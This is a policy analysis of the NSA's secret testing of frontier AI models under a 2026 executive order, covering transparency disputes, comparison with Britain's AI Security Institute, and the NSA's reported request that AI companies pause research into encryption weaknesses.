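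The intelligence agencies had much more money for AI. In May, current and former officials told reporters that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced computer chips for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). That is 900 times the civilian centre's yearly budget, but the money was for using AI rather than testing it, and it was not for the NSA alone. The NSA's spending on testing companies' models is not public.

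### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

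Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings the next day or heard about them. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which run on the developer's own systems, not open ones, which anyone can download. A covered model must have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the document doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

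This framework does not replace the public reports that CAISI used to write about DeepSeek's models, because those models are open. The logs seem like a useful safeguard, and the FISA Court did not require them for the NSA's "corporate store" of telephone records. But a record of who opened a model may not include what that person asked it to do, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the government may read the logs.

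The order classifies the benchmark but does not require secrecy for the framework, which the White House chose not to publish. As with the telephone records, secrecy is easier to defend for operational details, such as the test tasks, than for rules. The framework sets the rules on what the government may do with a company's product and which companies are covered.

Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued several federal agencies. Groups from the left and the right also called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the large companies had been able to read the rules, while most developers of open models had not. Knowing the rules lets a company plan its releases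 around them, which its smaller competitors cannot do.

In September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The pages did confirm that Trump's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and cause mistakes that openness could prevent. Later that month the government reached an agreement with the group about the lawsuit, but in the autumn the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal is documented in a letter from the office, unlike the reports about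 the framework's contents.

On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would also temporarily serve as National Cyber Director. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, among other officials, before making a determination. While Clayton holds both posts, he also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so the consultation is a weaker check than the order's text suggests.

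### Tester and user

In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He was talking about adopting the technology as well as testing it. The *New York Times* had reported that month, citing current and former officials, that the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

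These uses revive the conflict between signals intelligence and information assurance. If a model finds a new flaw in a widely used product during the 30 days, the manufacturer needs to know quickly, but the NSA's hackers could exploit the flaw until someone fixes it. A very capable model creates the same conflict on a larger scale, because giving it to defenders early would help them find and fix thousands of flaws, some of which the NSA may be exploiting.

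The order leans towards defence. It created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it encouraged officials to give rural hospitals and community banks access to covered models where appropriate. But it does not specify how to handle flaws that models find during government tests. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exempts flaws covered by some agreements with private companies, and the order calls for nondisclosure terms between the government and developers. Whether those terms could trigger the exemption depends on their wording, which is secret.

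There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model to keep an advantage for itself. But outsiders could not tell a delay for safety from a delay for spying. Cryptographers had similar trouble judging the NSA's advice on encryption after Dual EC.

### Why officials want the NSA

The strongest reason for using the NSA is its skill. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to test the best models by attacking them. Someone who has never broken into a well-defended network may not recognize when a model has come close to doing so. The NSA's staff also know which methods foreign hackers use, so they can judge whether a model would give those hackers anything new.

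Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. He called the agency the place "where our real computational brains are", Defense One reported. But he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, was also "strongly supportive" of letting the NSA evaluate the models' effect on national security, according to Privacy Daily's *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (2026). Support for the NSA's involvement is therefore not strictly partisan, and it is compatible with a role for the civilian centre.

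There is also good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Even Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and one of the order's sharpest critics, accepted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Publishing the tasks would also let a developer train a model on the answers, which would make its score meaningless. The benchmark therefore can't earn trust the way AES did, by letting cryptographers attack the whole design in public.

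The argument from skill is weaker than it looks, because the government decides which agencies get the money and staff to become skilled. NIST became better able to judge the NSA's advice after hiring more cryptographers. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director will seem unable to do the work. The NSA's own capacity is also uncertain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, noted that the agency had gone through a politically motivated purge of its leaders in 2025, and that the order did not explain how the NSA would staff the new tests. CISA, which is supposed to help, had lost a third of its employees.

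### The objections to secret tests

Hickok mainly objected that outsiders had no way to check the results under the order. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. By contrast, she said, regulators of medicines and cars publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and independent experts can later review the records. Federal researchers, for example, share car crash-test data with the public.

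The comparison is only partly fair. Publishing crash test results does not help anyone cause a crash, whereas a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help a hacker. But regulators can publish their standards and how a car performed without revealing the manufacturer's confidential designs. The comparison therefore supports publishing the framework and general results, but not the benchmark's tasks.

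Semafor agreed that secret tests of medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but doubted that the government had much to hide. Nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and private companies know more about this than officials do. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start, which could help it with both hacking and defence. This plausibly explains why officials want early access, but it will not reassure people who thought the purpose was to protect them. If the head start is the real aim, officials should say so, because people may otherwise take the NSA's silence about a model to mean that it is safe.

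The order also does not address privacy, although it covers early access to systems that companies have trained on vast amounts of personal information. Hickok thought this was a serious omission for an order that relied on an intelligence agency. Privacy was a known concern at the time. Two days after Trump signed the order, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, testified to a House subcommittee about the harms of AI (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*).

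Hickok also predicted that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and that foreign businesses would hesitate to depend on models that the US government could switch off overnight. Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers who hand their models to an American spy agency may face objections from their own governments. The precedents are mixed. ISO rejected the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck in 2018 because the agency would not explain them. But forecasts that foreigners would abandon American cloud companies after 2013 were mostly wrong, because the alternatives were worse. Foreign buyers will probably tolerate the NSA's role as long as American models are clearly better.

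### Neuberger and the Pentagon dispute

What the NSA may do with commercial AI was already in dispute in March. After Anthropic refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action. Hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal with the department and faced an immediate backlash. Within days, OpenAI announced new terms that barred intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans and barred the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from using its services. Many people still asked Altman to publish the contract, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

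In an essay for CNAS, Anne Neuberger wrote that the dispute reminded her of the "painful chasm" that had opened between Washington and Silicon Valley after Snowden's leaks. As the NSA's first chief risk officer, she had reviewed how the whole agency handled risk and transparency. She recalled that the agency faced "more than just a policy disagreement", because the public had lost trust in how the country gathered intelligence. According to CSIS's *Anne Neuberger*, she built the agency's risk management programme. She later led its Cybersecurity Directorate, which included the NSA's first unclassified organization for sharing threat information with companies.

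Her advice to ask whether a programme is wise, and not only lawful, applies to the AI tests too. Kosiba's public assurance in August was only that a human would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. Lawyers and judges also checked the telephone programme, but they did not ask whether people would accept it. Her directorate's unclassified work also shows that the NSA can deal openly with companies when it decides to.

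A company might welcome NSA testing of a model but forbid the agency's analysts to use it for surveillance. The order seems to allow for this, since it calls for "use" restrictions on the government's early access. But those restrictions are in the unpublished framework or in private agreements, so customers who wanted to see OpenAI's contract in March have even less information now.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

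Britain has kept its main AI testing body outside its spy agencies, whereas the NCSC, which handles cyber defence, is part of GCHQ. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It belongs to the science and technology ministry but works closely with the security agencies. The institute grew out of a task force whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, and it cooperates with the NCSC on hacking risks.

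The institute keeps the details of its tests confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them, but it publishes many of its findings. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models without naming them. Several could solve hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, published joint assessments of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of 2025 the institute reported that models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth around two years earlier.

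| | NSA's tests | CAISSI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | US Department of Defense | US Commerce Department | British science and technology ministry |
| Yearly budget | Not public | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Publishes findings | No | Not since summer 2026 | Yes, selectively |
| Formal power to block a model | No | No | No |

These publications show that a government can tell people roughly how well AI models hack without revealing its tests. They also weaken the case that only a spy agency can do this testing, though the British institute gets help from one. The institute relies on companies for access, chooses what to publish, and does not certify models as safe. Readers still have to trust that it reports unwelcome results, but they can compare its published findings with those of companies and academics, which nobody outside the government can do with the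 NSA's findings.

### Open rules and outside assessors

Hickok wanted the government to set a public evaluation standard instead, building on the work CAISI was doing with companies and American allies. Others have proposed establishing the testing by law. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing their most advanced models. A law would give companies a decision they could challenge and give Congress something to oversee, but it would create the mandatory system the order rules out.

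Private organizations could also assess AI models. A 2025 California bill proposed that the state approve independent organizations to certify models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection in lawsuits. Such assessors would have no spying mission, and several could check one another's results. But a developer could look for the most lenient assessor, as companies sometimes do with auditors, and private assessors would lack the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. They could replace much of CAISI's lost public work, but probably not the classified tests.

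The government could keep the NSA's benchmark secret and still publish the framework, a general description of the threshold, and yearly counts of the models it tested, designated and asked companies to delay. Such counts have been useful before. Because the intelligence agencies had to count FBI searches for Americans' messages, outsiders could see that these had fallen by more than 99 per cent. But the government's count of the software flaws it disclosed was hard to interpret without a count of those it kept secret. For AI models, the most informative count would be the number that officials had persuaded companies to hold back, with general reasons. Someone with a security clearance who does not answer to the NSA would have to check that count, as PCLOB's members checked the telephone programme by reading its classified files.

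## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI, and the NSA's request to pause

In early December 2026, some of the NSA's private dealings with AI companies became public. Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use and had reported them to the government. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. It had never given a comparable warning about Dual EC. But journalists reported that the agency had privately asked the companies to pause their research into these weaknesses, which the NSA has neither confirmed nor denied.

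### From private reports to a public warning

AI companies had published earlier results of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July, described the attack on HAWK and another on a cut-down version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The later findings affected systems that were in use, so the companies took them to the government first.

VandeHei said the private talks began in the summer. According to him, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian testing centre CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

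On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). OpenAI had paused too, but VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

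Anthropic still published new cryptography research on 30 November, so either it had finished that work earlier or the pause did not cover everything. The paper concerned lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, and described an attack that would need an impossibly large quantum computer. The paper was unrelated to the secret findings, but many people confused the two when the government issued its warning two days later.

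In that warning, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name them. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the faster move. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

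On the same day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years. The NSA pointed out that some devices check their software with methods built into the hardware, which nobody can update later. But readers had to reconcile the messages themselves, and Bitcoin's price plunged. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still move quickly.

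Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to calm people with a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses that "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and were withholding their methods. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government coordinated its own statement with theirs, and an American official said people did not need to hoard food.

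### The NSA's reply

Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering much broader rules. People doing sensitive AI work on cryptography would need government security clearances, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributed the story to two people familiar with the matter. The agency had already shown the proposals to AI companies.

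Two days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026)). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The statement is not really a denial, because an official could believe that a pause in one field does not slow technology in general. RSA similarly denied in 2013 that it had knowingly weakened its products, but did not deny that the NSA had paid it.

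| Claim | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Confirmed: the companies and the government both say so |
| The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The two companies say so, but outsiders cannot check |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused | Reported by Reuters, though VandeHei was unsure |
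| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Reported from two unnamed sources |
| Which methods are weak, and how weak | Unknown |
| Whether the NSA already knew | Unknown |

### How bad "broken" is

Outsiders tried to guess which methods were weak. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, collected their clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA encryption and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

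Cryptographers call a method broken when somebody finds an attack substantially faster than the best one known before. The best published attack on the elliptic curve P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years. If a new attack took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. An attack of 2^80 steps would take it two weeks. The word "weaknesses" could describe any of these cases, and the first public statements did not include the number of steps.

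If the rumour about P-256 is right, it does not support the old suspicion that the NSA planted a weakness in the curve. An attack on 256-bit curves in general would also work on Curve25519, the usual alternative, which is almost the same size and which the NSA did not design.

### Who gains from knowing first

When a company privately reports an encryption weakness to the NSA, the agency's defensive mission calls for a prompt warning, but its signals intelligence mission benefits for as long as people keep using the weak method.

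If a company reports an attack on a common encryption method on 1 July and the public hears of it on 2 December, an agency that knows the attack can use it for 154 days on messages whose senders think they are safe. It can also decrypt older messages it has recorded. Forward secrecy does not help, because an eavesdropper who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can work out each connection's temporary key from the recorded traffic. Switching later to post-quantum encryption protects only new messages.

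Even if there was no immediate threat to the public, as the assurance said, the weaknesses could still be useful to an intelligence agency. If an attack cost $10 million for each key, ordinary criminals could not use it to empty bank accounts, but an intelligence agency might pay that to read a foreign ministry's messages. An expensive attack can therefore come close to the NSA's ideal of a weakness that "nobody but us" can exploit, at least until another rich government finds it. There is no public evidence that the NSA used the companies' findings in this way, but the first look it reportedly wants would give it the opportunity every time.

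Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses before the companies found them. If it had known and kept them secret for spying, it could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive change by disclosing them earlier. The agency's 2015 advice not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves fits that suspicion, but its stated reason, worry about quantum computers, explains the advice equally well. VandeHei's report that the companies' progress "spooked" the NSA suggests that the agency had not known, though it might also have been alarmed to learn that others were about to find its secret.

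### Does the equities process apply?

The government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several departments decide whether to disclose a flaw, seems well suited to settling this. Its charter covers new flaws that an agency learns of, so on a plain reading it should cover these, even though a private company found them.

The process fits these findings badly, however. Soghoian thought it probably did not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It was designed with software in mind. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) also assumes software, citing a definition of a zero-day exploit as an attack that comes before the software's "creator" has a fix. Nobody can send out a patch for an elliptic curve, so users have to replace it, and everyone who relies on it needs to know about the weakness.

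The board also normally decides whether the government should share something only the government knows. Here the companies knew first and could have published without permission. The government could keep the findings secret only by persuading the companies to stay quiet, and the charter has no rules for that. The charter also exempts some agreements with private companies. The NSA's press release did not mention the process, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board considered the findings. Even if the board did, it had no evident say over the request to pause.

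### What outsiders would need to see

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which each company reported its findings, the NSA told NIST and CISA, and officials decided to warn the public. These dates would show how long the NSA held the information before sharing it, without revealing how an attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their "exact discovery timelines". The known facts are fairly favourable to the NSA. According to VandeHei, the companies told CAISI as well as the NSA, and the public warning came sooner than the companies had expected.

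An outsider would also want to know who inside the NSA saw the reports. A rule could keep the reports from the agency's hackers and code-breakers until the public had been warned. This rule would be hard to enforce, because the NSA merged its spying and defensive staff in 2016 and needs its best code-breakers to judge whether an attack is real. Someone outside the agency with a security clearance would have to check that the agency followed the rule.

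The government could also name the affected encryption methods and set a date for publishing the attacks. The objection is that an enemy could learn where to look from the names alone. That was a stronger reason for silence before the NSA published guidance on which methods to remove. Foreign code-breakers can read the guidance as well as Valsorda can, and they would have started with RSA and elliptic curves anyway. A hospital's technicians need the names to know which of their systems to replace first. But there is good reason to keep the methods of attack secret while so many systems remain exposed.

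### For and against a pause

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This argument is serious because a method for attacking common encryption would stay useful for years, whereas a stolen list of software flaws loses its value as people install patches. The companies also largely oversee their own security, and not doing the research would remove the risk of theft.

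Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported delaying publication when people need time to protect themselves. But she thought it wrong to delay the discoveries, because nobody can assume that they will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quoted a blunter version of this argument, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

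The companies' experience supports Goldwasser's point about slowing research. Two competitors separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third laboratory with similar models could probably do so too, and it might not comply with requests from the NSA. A pause would also stop the companies from testing the post-quantum standards that everyone is supposed to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point with approval in their joint statement. They did not mention the reported request, but the citation reads like a polite objection to it.

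A short pause while the companies improve their security is reasonable, but the case for an indefinite one is weak because its benefit shrinks as other laboratories catch up. VandeHei called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". He is probably right about the public warning, but it is too early to say the same of the secret requests, since outsiders don't know their terms or how long they will last.

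### Compared with 2013

| | Dual EC and the disclosures of 2013 | The findings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | Very probably the NSA, which chose the points | Mathematics that nobody had understood well enough |
| Who could exploit it | Whoever held one secret number | Anyone who finds the attack and can afford it |
| How the public learned | Outside researchers, then leaked documents | A warning from the NSA |
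| What the NSA had recommended | A generator of its own design | Standards from an open competition |
| NIST's first response | Reopened the standard for comment within five days | A short statement the next day, naming no algorithm |
| What journalists exposed | The campaign to weaken standards and the payment to RSA | The request to pause and the proposed rules |

The NSA behaved much better in 2026. It used what it had learned to move people away from weak encryption, whereas with Dual EC it had insisted on keeping the points that made a backdoor possible. But in both cases it made private requests to companies, and the public learned of them only from unnamed sources.

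NIST was less open in 2026 than in 2013. In September 2013, it promised to work with "the cryptographic community" on any vulnerabilities in its standards, and within weeks it had advised against Dual EC by name. Its statement of 3 December 2026 expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones. According to Soghoian, the statement did not seem to address the secret findings, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. He understood that the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret. NIST had a better reason for silence than in 2013, when it could drop Dual EC without exposing anybody. But its silence meant that the most useful technical advice came from the agency that cryptographers trusted least.

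People could still follow that advice without trusting the NSA. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) had cited the post-quantum project as evidence that NIST remained a largely trusted source of standards after Dual EC, and cryptographers from many countries had spent years attacking the designs in public. Cautious users can also keep an elliptic curve as a second layer, where even a weakened one does no harm. The clearances the NSA is reportedly considering would put this public testing at risk. If only cleared researchers may use the best AI models to attack encryption, cryptographers without clearance will be less able to check the next set of standards and will have to rely more on the agency's assurances.
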